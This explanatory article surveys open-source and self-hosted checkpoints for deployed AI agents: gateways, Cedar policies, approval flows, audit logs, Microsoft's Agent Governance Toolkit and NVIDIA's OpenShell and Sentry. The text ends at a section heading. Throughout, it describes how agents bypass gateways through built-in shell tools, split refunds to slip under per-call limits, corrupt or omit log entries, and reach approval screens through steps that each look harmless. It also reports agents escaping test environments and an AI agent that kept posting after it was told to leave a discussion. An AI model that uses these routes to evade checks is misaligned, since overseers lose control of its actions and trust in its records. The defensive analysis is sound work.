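# Open-source and self-hosted infrastructure for controlling deployed AI agents

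## How an agent's actions are checked, and what "open" means here

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by using other software. It can send emails, query databases, change program code or pay out money, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Organisations that let agents act on real systems commonly put other software between the agent and those systems. This software can allow an action, refuse it, hold it until a person approves, or record it. Each place where this can happen is a checkpoint. Some companies sell checkpoints as online services. Others publish the source code for free, so organisations can run the software on machines they control, which is called self-hosting.

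Checkpoints exist because nobody can yet rely on the model alone. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a customer's email can redirect the agent that processes it, an attack known as prompt injection. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models against eight attack scenarios. Refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents a design in which every control has to hold even after an attacker has completely taken over the agent.

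An organisation that accepts this argument moves the decision from the model to the checkpoint, which it then has to trust. Organisations often trust a checkpoint because its code is public or because they host it themselves. How good these reasons are depends on what a checkpoint does, which is easiest to see by following a single action.

### A refund, step by step

A retailer might use an agent to handle customer complaints by chat. A customer writes that their furniture arrived broken, and the agent decides to refund $4,000. The retailer's rule allows the agent to refund up to $500 on its own.

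The agent cannot move money directly. Its model produces a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool (here, one that processes refunds) and gives its arguments (an order number and an amount). Many agents send these messages in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for how agents find and call tools. The message goes to a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. *Agent gateway*, an IBM explainer (Hayes and Downie, 2026), describes it as a single control point that routes requests, manages permissions and logs activity. Companies have long used gateways for ordinary programs, whose calls were fixed in advance by a developer, but an agent chooses its calls as it runs.

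The gateway holds the message and sends a query to the policy engine, the component that compares a requested action with written rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, documents a nearly identical case for AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway passes on the user's identity and other details from a login token, the tool's name, the gateway's own address, and the arguments, which in this example are order 12345 and an amount of 450. The rule, written in AWS's open-source policy language Cedar, permits the call if the username is "refund-agent" and the amount is below 500. The engine refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it.

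Even here, a rule can differ slightly from the requirement it is meant to enforce. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a business requirement of "$500 or less", but the rule printed beneath it permits only amounts under $500, so the software would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The difference is minor, but nobody would find it without reading the rule itself.

Cedar can only answer allow or deny, so on this rule alone the $4,000 request would fail. The retailer would rather have the engine return "hold for approval". Podala Narasimha shows how to do this with a policy for agents that manage servers. The policy returns one field for whether the action is permissible and another for whether a person must approve it first. If approval is needed, the gateway suspends the call and shows a supervisor the requester's identity, the agent's rationale and the exact arguments. The approval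 expires, and it applies only to a hash (a digital fingerprint) of that tool and those arguments, so nobody can reuse approval for $4,000 on order 12345 for a different order.

Once the supervisor approves, the gateway forwards the call, the payment system makes the payment, and the result returns to the agent. The audit log records the request, the decision, the version of the rule in force and the approver's name. Someone must decide in advance whether agents stop or continue unchecked if the policy engine fails. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) say that agents must stop wherever a regulator requires the guarantee.

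### What each part can and cannot observe

A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. Kodathala tested an external gateway with two agent runtimes and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The models used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, so the gateway received no calls. The retailer's agent could bypass a gateway in the same way if it had the payment company's password and could run a short script.

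A sandbox runtime is meant to close that route by running the agent in an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and credentials. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent's machine can reach only the gateway, the model and the service that looks up network addresses. The passwords for the real systems stay behind the gateway. A sandbox operates on files, processes and connections, so it cannot identify an action such as a refund. *AgentKernel* (2026) contrasts sandboxes, which are hard to bypass but carry no information about purpose, with guardrails, which check what an agent is trying to do but are easier to bypass. It proposes using the check on purpose to produce a list of permitted operations, which the operating system then enforces on the tool.

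*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) traces the difficulty to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the operating system decides which files a browser may write, and the browser decides which cookies go to which website, so each rule is enforced at the layer that has the information needed to apply it. An agent turns a broad instruction directly into low-level actions, with no layer in between to enforce a rule such as "no refunds without good reason".

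The gateway has the order number and the amount, but it cannot check whether the furniture was broken. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway leaves a model as easy to deceive as before, and only limits a deceived model to what the verified user may do. An injected request for $450 in the name of a user with refund rights would therefore go through. On simulated banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that attackers had induced, and also one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Kodathala built the system under test and the numbers are small, but one would expect this pattern from fixed rules, which block any call that breaks them, whether malicious or innocent.

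So would eight refunds of $499 and one of $8, which come to $4,000. AWS's rule depends only on the request in hand and contains no memory of earlier ones. A limit on the number of calls per hour helps against the crudest version. Kaptein and colleagues think the problem is general, because the violations that organisations fear most lie in sequences: reading a customer database is routine, and so is sending an email, but one after the other may be a data leak. They propose rules that take the history as an input. Each rule *j* is a function

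π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

which returns the probability that the next action would break the rule. A identifies the agent, P is the list of steps it has taken so far on the task, s* is the proposed action with its arguments, and Σ holds facts about the organisation's other agents, such as who has opened restricted files. An ordinary permission list uses only A and the type of action. A refund rule of the fuller kind could add up everything the agent has paid out during the task and, with Σ, what the retailer's other agents have paid the same customer.

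The engine combines the rules' scores, π_j, into one score, v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j), and allows, pauses or blocks the action depending on v. Three rules that each return 0.2 give 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, so several weak suspicions can together pause a harmless action. Kaptein and colleagues present the framework without experiments and concede that there is not yet enough labelled data to turn such scores into real probabilities. They also note that if the agent writes a script and runs it as one step, the engine cannot see a violation inside it, even if it tracks the agent's history, unless the sandbox reports the script's separate operations.

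The supervisor, too, sees only what the screen shows. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with a lot of text to read and little time may approve an action without properly checking it, and that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval screen through steps that each look harmless. The frequency of the gateway's approval requests therefore matters as much as whether it makes them at all.

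The reliability of an audit log depends almost entirely on who writes it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the only writer of the log was the harness, the program that calls tools on the model's behalf. They then gave one harness a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it so that later edits show. They made the harness omit or invent entries in 28 runs, and the chain verified in all 28 because nobody had edited the log after the harness wrote it. Even without tampering, SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, dropped tool calls from its log in 19 of 28 runs.

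A human panel that read the records carefully flagged only 37% of those that Dai and colleagues had altered, and 10% of the clean ones. Comparing the records with a second ledger kept outside the harness exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. If the gateway runs outside the agent's own program, it can keep that second ledger as well as block actions.

The same reasoning applies to the supervisor's approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that promises a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's name, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that email. Zhao counts the promise as broken, provided the server's log is complete. For the retailer, an entry by the agent that a supervisor agreed proves only that the agent's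 software made the entry. Proof of the approval requires a record from the gateway or the login system that includes the order and the amount. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record and that these do not include the arguments, so a log could meet the draft's minimum without containing the $4,000 figure.

### Four questions inside the word "open"

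A vendor that calls such a gateway open may mean several things, but the term usually refers to the licence. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), which the non-profit Open Source Initiative uses to approve licences, requires that, in addition to reading the source, anyone may modify the code, pass it on and use it for any purpose, including business.

Approved licences come in two main families. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and resell the code, even inside a closed product. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires whoever distributes a modified version to keep it under the same licence. A company that only runs a modified gateway on its own server doesn't distribute it, so this requirement doesn't apply. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* describes a variant meant to cover this case, which requires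 the operator to offer the source to people who communicate with the modified program over a network. It is less clear whether a shopper who chats with an agent is communicating with the gateway behind it.

Two other arrangements are often called open source. A source-available licence lets people read the code but forbids some uses, typically offering a competing service. The Open Source Initiative's *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* classes such licences as proprietary and calls it deception to market them as open source. Open core is a business model in which the basic product is open source and the company sells further features. For an open-core checkpoint, it matters a good deal whether the approval screen and the log export are open source or paid features.

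An open-source licence doesn't determine whose machines run the software. In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, argues that a person can control a program someone else wrote if it is free software, but can never control a service someone else runs. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a customer's security team can set rules in Cedar, an open-source language, without changing the agent's code, and a gateway in AWS's service applies them. The customer can study the whole language but still has to trust AWS about what happens on AWS's machines.

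A gateway's interface can be open even if its code is closed. If the gateway accepts tool calls in a published format, the retailer can replace it without rebuilding the agent.

Projects also differ in who decides what goes into the next version and which licence it appears under. Riehle (2023), in *The Future of the Open Source Definition*, points out that the definition does not cover this. Riehle distinguishes community projects, which make decisions in public, from vendor-owned ones, where a single company holds the rights and plans in private. Such companies usually require outside contributors to sign over rights to their code, which lets the company change the licence later. Riehle considers that change a "foregone conclusion" once a product has found its market, and cites MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp. This forecast is based on database and infrastructure companies, and some vendors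 may never change theirs. If a licence does change, the versions already published stay under the old one, and anyone may continue developing them as a separate copy, called a fork, though somebody then has to maintain it.

The answers can occur in any combination. The first row of the table below describes AWS's service, and the others are made-up examples of gateways the retailer might choose.

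| Gateway | Licence | Whose machines | Interface to tools | Who controls the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's AgentCore | Open-source rule language within a commercial service | AWS's | Published (MCP) | AWS |
| Start-up's free gateway, self-hosted | Permissive | The retailer's | Published | The start-up |
| Community gateway, rented from a cloud company | Permissive | The cloud company's | Published | Many firms, through a foundation |
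| Readable code with a ban on competing services | Source-available | The retailer's | The vendor's own | The vendor |
| Closed product installed on site | Proprietary | The retailer's | Published | The vendor |

### Adoption, auditability and independence

People expect openness to do three things for oversight. One is to increase adoption, meaning who uses a tool and how much. A free download removes the need for a purchase, and Riehle describes how vendors use open source to gain initial access to customers. Adoption is harder to measure, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and private installations may not report their use. Even a tool that is installed and running may not control an agent. AWS's policy engine, for example, has a mode that evaluates each call and logs the decision without enforcing it. This is sensible for testing, but a retailer that never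 leaves that mode won't block any of its agent's calls with the engine.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a task and afterwards. For checkpoints, it helps to separate three levels, because success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

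The most basic level of checking is reading the code and the rules, which is how a person would find the missing dollar in AWS's example. An open licence lets people read the code but not the retailer's own rules, which are usually private.

A harder level is confirming that the published code is what actually runs. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this for an agent on a remote server using remote attestation, a hardware-backed cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running. Their check caught every change they simulated to the guardrail's code, the proof or the agent's reply. Replies took 25 to 38% longer, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one. They warn that this does not prove the agent is safe. One content filter in their trial caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and a dishonest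 operator can study an open-source filter for ways around it.

The remaining level is checking the records of what happened. Zhao holds that a statement such as "a person approves every large refund" can be checked only after someone specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. If a record is missing, the verdict may be "undecidable". The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging, from December 2027 for listed uses and from August 2028 for regulated products. As Zhao observes, it does not specify which records would settle a given claim. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that an audit trail can capture every action and still not establish that the agent's intent was legitimate.

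Anyone who calls a check independent needs to specify whom it is independent of. A checkpoint is independent of the agent if the agent can neither change the rules nor write the only log. Checks inside the agent's own program don't meet this standard, and Kaptein and colleagues call them "self-regulation". Independence from the model developer matters because the company that trained the model has a stake in how its conduct looks. Independence from the tool vendor means that oversight can continue if the vendor raises its prices, changes the licence or closes. Independence from the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, means that someone outside that organisation can find out what happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes the word "verified" also state who checked, on what evidence, how separate the checker was from the actor, and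 when the checking stopped.

Self-hosting affects these unevenly. If the retailer installs an open-source gateway on its own servers, out of the agent's reach, it no longer depends on the agent's good behaviour or the model developer's assurances, and it needs little from the vendor beyond updates. But the retailer also sets the $500 limit, can raise it to $5,000 on a busy weekend, and owns the disk that holds the log. It helps to give the gateway to a different team from the one that runs the agent, and Zhao's model treats such a team as an independent writer. A regulator or a customer in a dispute may not accept that the team is independent. If the retailer regularly deposits a fingerprint of the log with an outside party, later edits can be detected, but not refunds that were never logged. A vendor's hosted service can be better on this point, because the vendor may hold a record that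 the retailer cannot rewrite, provided the contract and settings keep it that way.

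## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: free controls built into the agent's own program

The retailer could get its refund checkpoint free from Microsoft, which released the Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April 2026. The toolkit is a collection of software packages that check an agent's actions before they happen. It has the permissive MIT licence and runs on the user's own machines. Unlike a gateway, it usually runs inside the same program as the agent, which makes it easy to install but is also what critics object to most.

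Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists seven packages, which users can install separately. Agent OS is the policy engine. Agent Mesh gives each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000. Agent Runtime assigns agents to privilege levels and includes a kill switch. Agent SRE restricts an agent if more than 1% of its actions break policy. The other three handle compliance reports, signed plug-ins and agent training.

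Developers usually build agents on a framework, a library such as LangChain that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. Frameworks have hooks, places where a developer can insert extra code, and the toolkit attaches to these. When the model requests a tool, the hook passes the tool's name and arguments to the policy engine. If the engine allows the call, the program runs the tool and logs the result. Otherwise, it logs the reason for the refusal and doesn't run the tool. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that the MCP specification has no built-in step for checking a call against a policy before it runs.

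### The refund rule

Developers can write the toolkit's rules in YAML (a plain text format for settings), in the policy languages Cedar and Rego, or in a few lines of Python. A Microsoft engineer who posts as mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, gives an example in which two people must approve any action whose name starts with "delete_". Adapted to the retailer, the rule would look like this:

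```python
Policy.require_approval(
    actions=["refund_over_500"],
    min_approvals=1,
    approval_timeout_minutes=30,
)
```

In this form the rule matches the name of an action and ignores the amount, so the retailer would split its refund tool in two. One, refund_up_to_500, would run immediately and reject larger sums in its own code. The other, refund_over_500, would wait up to half an hour for a supervisor. The $4,000 request would have to go through the second tool.

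This works, but it moves the $500 limit from the policy into a tool's code, so an auditor who read only the policy would have to trust the tool's name. A Cedar rule on the first tool could put the limit back in the policy, but Cedar has no "hold for approval" outcome, so the retailer would need both kinds of rule.

It would also need to make sure the rules are loaded. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, an engine with no policies allows every action, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". A strict mode instead blocks any action that no rule permits. If the engine hits an error while evaluating a rule, it blocks the action.

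Microsoft acknowledges other gaps. The engine evaluates each action separately, so the eight refunds of $499 would pass unless the retailer also capped the number of calls. The log records the agent's attempted actions and the engine's decisions, but not whether the money arrived.

### How Microsoft measured its claims

At launch, Microsoft advertised that 99% of the toolkit's decisions take less than 0.1 milliseconds. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026), dated two days later, describes how the company tested this. Engineers ran most operations 1,000 times on one Windows 11 computer, after discarding 100 warm-up runs. Everything ran in a single process, without network traffic.

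| What the test included | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.009 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Policy check, trust score, privilege check and audit log | 0.07 ms | 0.42 ms |

The advertised figure is accurate for the policy check, even with 100 rules loaded. With the other controls switched on, the slowest 1% of actions took more than four times the advertised limit, mostly because of the audit log. This hardly matters in practice, because a single call to a language model takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds by Microsoft's estimate, and a supervisor takes minutes. Delays are longer for agents that exchange messages across a network, and Microsoft tells users to expect 5 to 50 milliseconds for each exchange.

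The claim about risks is harder to assess. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its ten main risks for AI agents in December 2025. Microsoft called its toolkit the first to address all ten, and supported this by matching each risk to a feature. For example, it matched cascading failures to circuit breakers and rogue agents to the kill switch. This shows that the toolkit has a feature for each risk, but does not measure how often those features stop an attack.

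The project's own documentation gives a more cautious assessment. Microsoft's *Integration Tiers* grades the toolkit against OWASP's ten risks plus untraceability, and finds that a complete installation fully covers untraceability and seven of OWASP's ten. It partly covers the other three, which are supply-chain attacks, poisoned memory, and people trusting an agent too readily.

Even some of the full grades look generous. The toolkit gets one for goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, because it scans inputs for injected instructions. But Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. It can still block the forbidden action that follows, which is arguably the more important protection, but this doesn't cover the whole risk.

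Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* also claims a "0% bypass rate", compared with a 26.67% violation rate when the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt. The 0% figure is close to true by definition, because a fixed rule gives the same answer whenever the program checks it. The figure can't include actions the program takes without calling the engine.

### Why give it away?

Microsoft says agent governance is too important for any single vendor to control. There is also a commercial reason to give such software away, which economists explain with the theory of complements. Two products are complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as cheap printers raise demand for ink. A firm that sells both may earn more by charging little or nothing for one. Software suits this strategy because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make.

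The calculation is simple. Suppose a firm could sell product A to *q* customers at price *p*. If it gives A away instead, it sells Δ*Q* more units of product B, each with a profit of *m*. Free distribution then pays when

*m* × Δ*Q* > *p* × *q*

plus whatever the firm spends on supporting the extra users of A.

The most obvious candidate for product B is Agent 365, Microsoft's paid service for keeping track of an organisation's agents. It gives each agent an identity in Microsoft's login system, lists the agents in an admin centre, and sends data about their behaviour to Microsoft's security products. It became generally available on 1 May 2026. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), updated in late July, lists the price as $15 per user per month, with no extra charge for Microsoft 365 E7 subscribers.

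Each Agent 365 licence is assigned to a person and covers all agents that act on that person's behalf, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* (2026). At the list price, a company with 10,000 licensed employees would pay $1.8 million a year. If Microsoft could have sold the toolkit for a total of, say, $2 million a year, it would earn the same revenue from about 11,000 additional Agent 365 users. Microsoft therefore earns more when more employees start using agents, but not directly when one employee goes from two agents to twenty.

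Microsoft describes the two products as "fully complementary" and compares the toolkit to a bouncer and Agent 365 to a security camera. The toolkit decides whether an action may go ahead, while Agent 365 collects information about what happened across the organisation. Engineers can link the toolkit's agent identities to Microsoft's and send its records to the same dashboards. Microsoft also sells cloud computing for running agents. The launch post recommends its Azure cloud as the fastest route to production, and Siddique, the engineer who created the toolkit, presents the toolkit, Microsoft's agent framework and its paid hosting as parts of one stack.

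None of this proves that the toolkit raises sales of Agent 365, and it may reduce sales to some customers. Sanfilippo (2026), in *Agent 365 Not Necessarily Required for Agent Governance*, advises that organisations with few agents may manage with Microsoft's other governance features and skip Agent 365. A retailer with one refund agent could likewise use the free toolkit instead of Agent 365, since the toolkit already provides rules, approvals and a log. A bank with thousands of agents is more likely to want both.

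The strategy also limits how far Microsoft can lock users in. Microsoft says that the core packages work offline, need no Microsoft cloud service and store their rules and logs in standard formats. Amazon could legally offer the toolkit as a paid service. But Microsoft can still decide where to put new features, and it has a reason to reserve tools for managing many agents, which the toolkit currently lacks, for its paid product.

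### Who uses it and who controls it

The most detailed adoption figures come from imran-siddique's *Propose Agent Governance Toolkit for Sandbox stage* (2026), an application to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In May the project had 76 contributors and more than 214,000 downloads a month from Python's main software archive.

The download figure covers 42 packages, an average of about 5,100 each, and one full installation downloads several of them. In the same application, Siddique reported 52,949 copies of the code repository in 14 days but 23,129 page views. People usually look at a page before they copy a repository, so automated systems probably made many of the copies. These numbers show real interest in a project that was then two months old, but they can't establish how many agents run under its rules.

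Integrations are better evidence, since another project has to accept the code. Dify, a platform for building agents, offers the toolkit in its marketplace, and the LlamaIndex framework has merged an integration. The launch post also listed Haystack, another framework, as having merged one, but Microsoft's later FAQ showed that integration as still under review.

In June Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification to the toolkit. This open specification defines five points in an agent's work where a control can be placed, from the user's input to the final output. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) names KPMG and Zscaler as customers, and IBM and CrewAI among the partners. It quotes an IBM executive as saying that IBM has used the specification to build agents for clients. Most of the others had endorsed the specification and were still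 building their integrations.

People outside Microsoft have been slower to gain control of the project than to use it. Siddique's application first described contributors from other companies as maintainers, the people with authority to approve changes. A reviewer at OpenSSF called the submission "a bit misleading" and also objected to the term "production-grade". Siddique removed the term and cut the list to three maintainers, all from Microsoft. Within days, a further revision named six maintainers from four organisations. It is too early to say whether the new maintainers could overrule Microsoft. One account in the discussion, which advised Siddique on how to win over the committee, turned out to be an AI agent. It posted again after a committee member told it to leave.

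Microsoft said at launch that it hoped to hand the project to a foundation, which would let several companies share control. Siddique applied to OpenSSF, LF AI & Data, and the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The OpenSSF reviewer replied that only one foundation can take a project and asked what the plan was. Siddique said the aim was to find the best fit, but did not choose one.

The toolkit seems not to have moved from Microsoft to AAIF by late 2026. AAIF's alphabetical list of the projects it hosts starts with Agent Router, and the Agent Governance Toolkit would come before that. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's assessment written after version 4 came out, advises companies to wait for the move before they commit to the toolkit in production. It also warns that even minor releases may require migration work.

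### The agent and its guard in one program

*AgentKernel*, published in September 2026, makes the main technical criticism, which is that a policy engine loaded as a library lies inside the same trust boundary as the agent it governs. A trust boundary surrounds the parts of a system that have to trust one another, and code within a single program generally shares memory and permissions. If an attacker takes over that program, the engine can't be relied on to enforce its rules.

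The criticism applies only when the program around the model is itself compromised. If a customer's message merely fools the model, the model still has to request the $4,000 refund through the program, and the rule will still stop it. Such a compromise matters most when an agent can run code or holds valuable passwords.

*AgentKernel* proposes a competing design, and its ratings of other products rest on its authors' reading of public documents and code as of May 2026. But Microsoft itself describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware and says it does not provide operating-system or hardware isolation. It recommends adding filters on the model's inputs and outputs above the toolkit, and containers and network restrictions below it. NVIDIA's OpenShell is one product that provides this kind of isolation. *AgentKernel* also accepts that the toolkit could run on top of a stronger outer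 layer.

Microsoft's other answer is to run the policy engine as a separate process, called a sidecar, next to the agent. The rules and the engine then have their own memory, and a fault in the agent's program doesn't automatically reach them. Microsoft sets out what users gain and lose with each arrangement:

| | Library, basic use | Library, full use | Sidecar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work required | 10 to 50 lines of code in the agent | Over 100 lines, specific to the framework | None in the agent's code, but someone must route tool calls through the sidecar |
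| Risks covered, out of 11 | 6 fully, 4 partly | 8 fully, 3 partly | 5 partly |
| Audit log | Hash chain | Hash chain | Simple record of requests |
| Trust scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detection of unusual behaviour | No | Yes | No |

The sidecar gives up many features and, for now, only partly solves the problem. It doesn't intercept tool calls by itself, so the software that runs the agent has to send each call to the sidecar and wait for the answer. Microsoft acknowledges that an agent that doesn't go through that software isn't governed. Although the decision engine is separate from the agent, the step that consults it may not be. Microsoft plans to add automatic interception.

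Speed is a poor reason to prefer the library. Even if a separate process added 10 milliseconds, the high end of Microsoft's estimate for a network round trip, that would be only 5% of the time the fastest model call takes. The stronger reasons are convenience and the extra features, which need access to the agent's inner workings.

The library's audit log has a hash chain, but the agent's own program writes it, and Dai and colleagues showed that such a chain doesn't reveal entries the program omitted or invented. The sidecar's log has no hash chain, but a separate process writes it. It may therefore be better evidence in a dispute over who approved a refund, as long as the call went through the sidecar.

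In the standard scheme that mosiddi describes, new agents start with few privileges and gain more as their trust scores rise. An agent with a score of 900 or above gets full access to the system and may modify policies, so the checkpoint would no longer be independent of that agent, wherever the engine runs. Administrators can change the thresholds and levels, and a retailer whose agents can pay out money would be wise to let only people change the rules.

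Because the rules are in an open format, other companies can enforce them from outside the agent's program. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* describes an open-source converter that turns a policy file into rules for the company's commercial firewall. The firewall blocks connections to unauthorised tools even if the agent ignores its policy. A connection rule can stop the refund agent from reaching the payroll system, but it can't distinguish a $400 refund from a $4,000 one.

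## NVIDIA OpenShell and Sentry: open software with a hardware monitor

OpenShell is a free sandbox runtime from NVIDIA that restricts an agent's network connections and its access to files and passwords. NVIDIA released it in March 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It enforces its rules from outside the agent's program, whereas Microsoft's toolkit usually runs inside that program. In September NVIDIA added Sentry, a monitor that runs on a separate processor. OpenShell works on many companies' machines, but Sentry needs an NVIDIA chip.

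### The refund agent inside OpenShell

The retailer could probably move its refund agent into OpenShell without rewriting it. *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (Ashley, 2026) reports that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run in it unmodified. NVIDIA's product page describes four parts of OpenShell: a sandbox for each agent, a supervisor for each sandbox, a gateway that manages them all, and a policy prover.

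The sandbox contains the agent's program and everything that program starts. Red Hat, which sells a business version of Linux, lists three restrictions enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system. Landlock limits which files a program can open, seccomp limits which operations it can request from the kernel, and a network namespace separates its connections from the rest of the machine. These limits also apply to any code the agent writes. Kaptein and colleagues worried that a policy engine can't see inside a script that an agent runs as a single step. In this sandbox, the kernel checks each of the script's file operations as it happens.

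Network traffic can leave the sandbox only through the supervisor, which compares each request with a written policy. The policy is a YAML file, and OpenShell refuses whatever the file doesn't permit. According to Red Hat, the supervisor's rules can cover the server an agent connects to and also the method, path and headers of each web request. That is enough to let an agent read a record while stopping it from changing the same record. A policy for the refund agent might work like this:

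| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Read order 12345 in the order system | The supervisor allows it |
| Change order 12345 in the same system | The supervisor refuses |
| Send a refund request to the retailer's refund gateway | The supervisor allows it, and the gateway applies the $500 limit |
| Contact the payment company directly | The supervisor refuses |
| Open a file outside the agent's folder | The kernel refuses |

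The retailer still needs its refund gateway because the refund amount is usually in the body of a request, which rules about methods and paths don't cover. OpenShell makes that gateway the agent's only way to issue refunds. In Kodathala's tests, agents bypassed a gateway with their built-in shell and web tools, but OpenShell would apply the same limits to those tools as to everything else in the sandbox.

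The agent also never holds the real password for the refund gateway. The supervisor keeps it outside the sandbox and inserts it into a request only after approving both the connection and the password's use. If a planted instruction makes the agent email its password to a stranger, the stranger does not receive the real one.

OpenShell's Gateway is a control centre from which administrators start sandboxes and distribute policies, while the supervisor does the checking that other companies' gateways do. Anyone who gets into the Gateway can change the rules for every agent it manages. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in a directory of security tools, Gateways could start without a configured login method until version 0.1.6, released on 27 October 2026.

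The policy prover checks whether a policy permits too much. An administrator first sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do. If *P*(*a*) means that the policy permits action *a*, and *C*(*a*) means that the ceiling permits it, the prover in effect searches for an action that satisfies

*P*(*a*) ∧ ¬*C*(*a*)

The prover checks whether any action exists that the policy permits but the ceiling forbids. If none exists, the policy passes. If one does, the prover returns it as an example. Suppose the ceiling forbids changes to payroll, and an engineer edits the policy to let the refund agent send data to any internal server. The prover would return a payroll change that the new policy permits. It also accounts for permissions that come from connected services, which someone reading only the policy file could easily miss.

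The proof covers the policy as OpenShell models it. It can't detect a mistake in the supervisor's code or a ceiling that someone set too high. It also checks only that the policy permits no more than the ceiling allows, so AWS's rule that wrongly blocked a refund of exactly $500 would pass.

OpenShell logs every decision to allow or refuse a request and exports the log in the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open format for security records. Because OpenShell makes these decisions outside the agent's workload, its log can serve as the separate ledger that Dai and colleagues tested, though the retailer could still edit it.

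### If the supervisor disconnects

An agent whose supervisor crashes should lose its network access, because its traffic has no other way out and the real passwords are on the supervisor's side. The kernel's limits should stay in force, since a Linux process can't remove Landlock or seccomp restrictions from itself. The agent could keep working with the files in its sandbox but couldn't pay a refund. These conclusions are inferred from the design, and a retailer should still confirm them by killing a supervisor on a test machine, because a badly chosen recovery setting can undo these protections.

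A supervisor that keeps running but loses contact with the Gateway is the harder case. If it continues to apply the last policy it received, customers still get their refunds, but an administrator can't revoke the agent's permission. If it refuses everything, a network fault stops all refunds. For payments, refusing everything fits Kaptein and colleagues' rule that agents must stop wherever a regulator requires the guarantee. The retailer needs to find out what its own installation does before it relies on the Gateway in an emergency.

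### Sentry, a monitor on its own chip

On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with Sentry. By then, several AI developers had reported agents escaping from test environments. The best-known case was the July incident involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) compares the platform to a web browser. Browsers made the internet safe enough for shopping by isolating each page, which worked better than asking website developers to promise good behavior.

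OpenShell runs on the same machine as the agent, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the Linux kernel might take over the machine and switch off the supervisor, and better rules can't fix this. Sentry runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4, which is a data processing unit (DPU) that handles a server's network traffic and runs its own software. In NVIDIA's design, the BlueField-4 is on the server's only path to the AI model, so the agent can't get its next decision from the model without going through the DPU.

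*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes how the monitor works. The DOCA Tower component decrypts the agent's traffic, checks it against rules and passes it on. Another component, DOCA Argus, reads the server's memory from outside to find out which programs are running and whether anyone has tampered with them. Sentry can combine information from both, so it could, for instance, accept a refund request only from a program whose hash matches an approved one.

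Sentry also uses AI models to detect drift. In NVIDIA's usage, an agent drifts when it moves away from its operator's original instructions, perhaps because a prompt was ambiguous or a tool was missing (Abinaya, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners*). Fixed rules can't anticipate every case, so these models are a reasonable addition, but they will miss some drift and flag some work that follows the instructions.

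NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. Cutting the path to the model would stop the agent from choosing new actions, but a script already running on the server would continue until something stopped it. The figure measures how fast Sentry reacts to a violation, not how many violations it recognises. Sentry might miss the injected $450 refund, for example, because it could look entirely normal.

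The separate chip can also support independent oversight. NVIDIA designed the BlueField-4's network controls so that even a customer who rents a whole server from a cloud company can't tamper with them. A cloud company could use the same separation to run Sentry on the retailer's rented servers and keep a record that the retailer can't rewrite. But the cloud company could then read the decrypted traffic, including customers' complaints. On servers the retailer owns, the chip protects against the agent but not against the retailer.

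### The five principles

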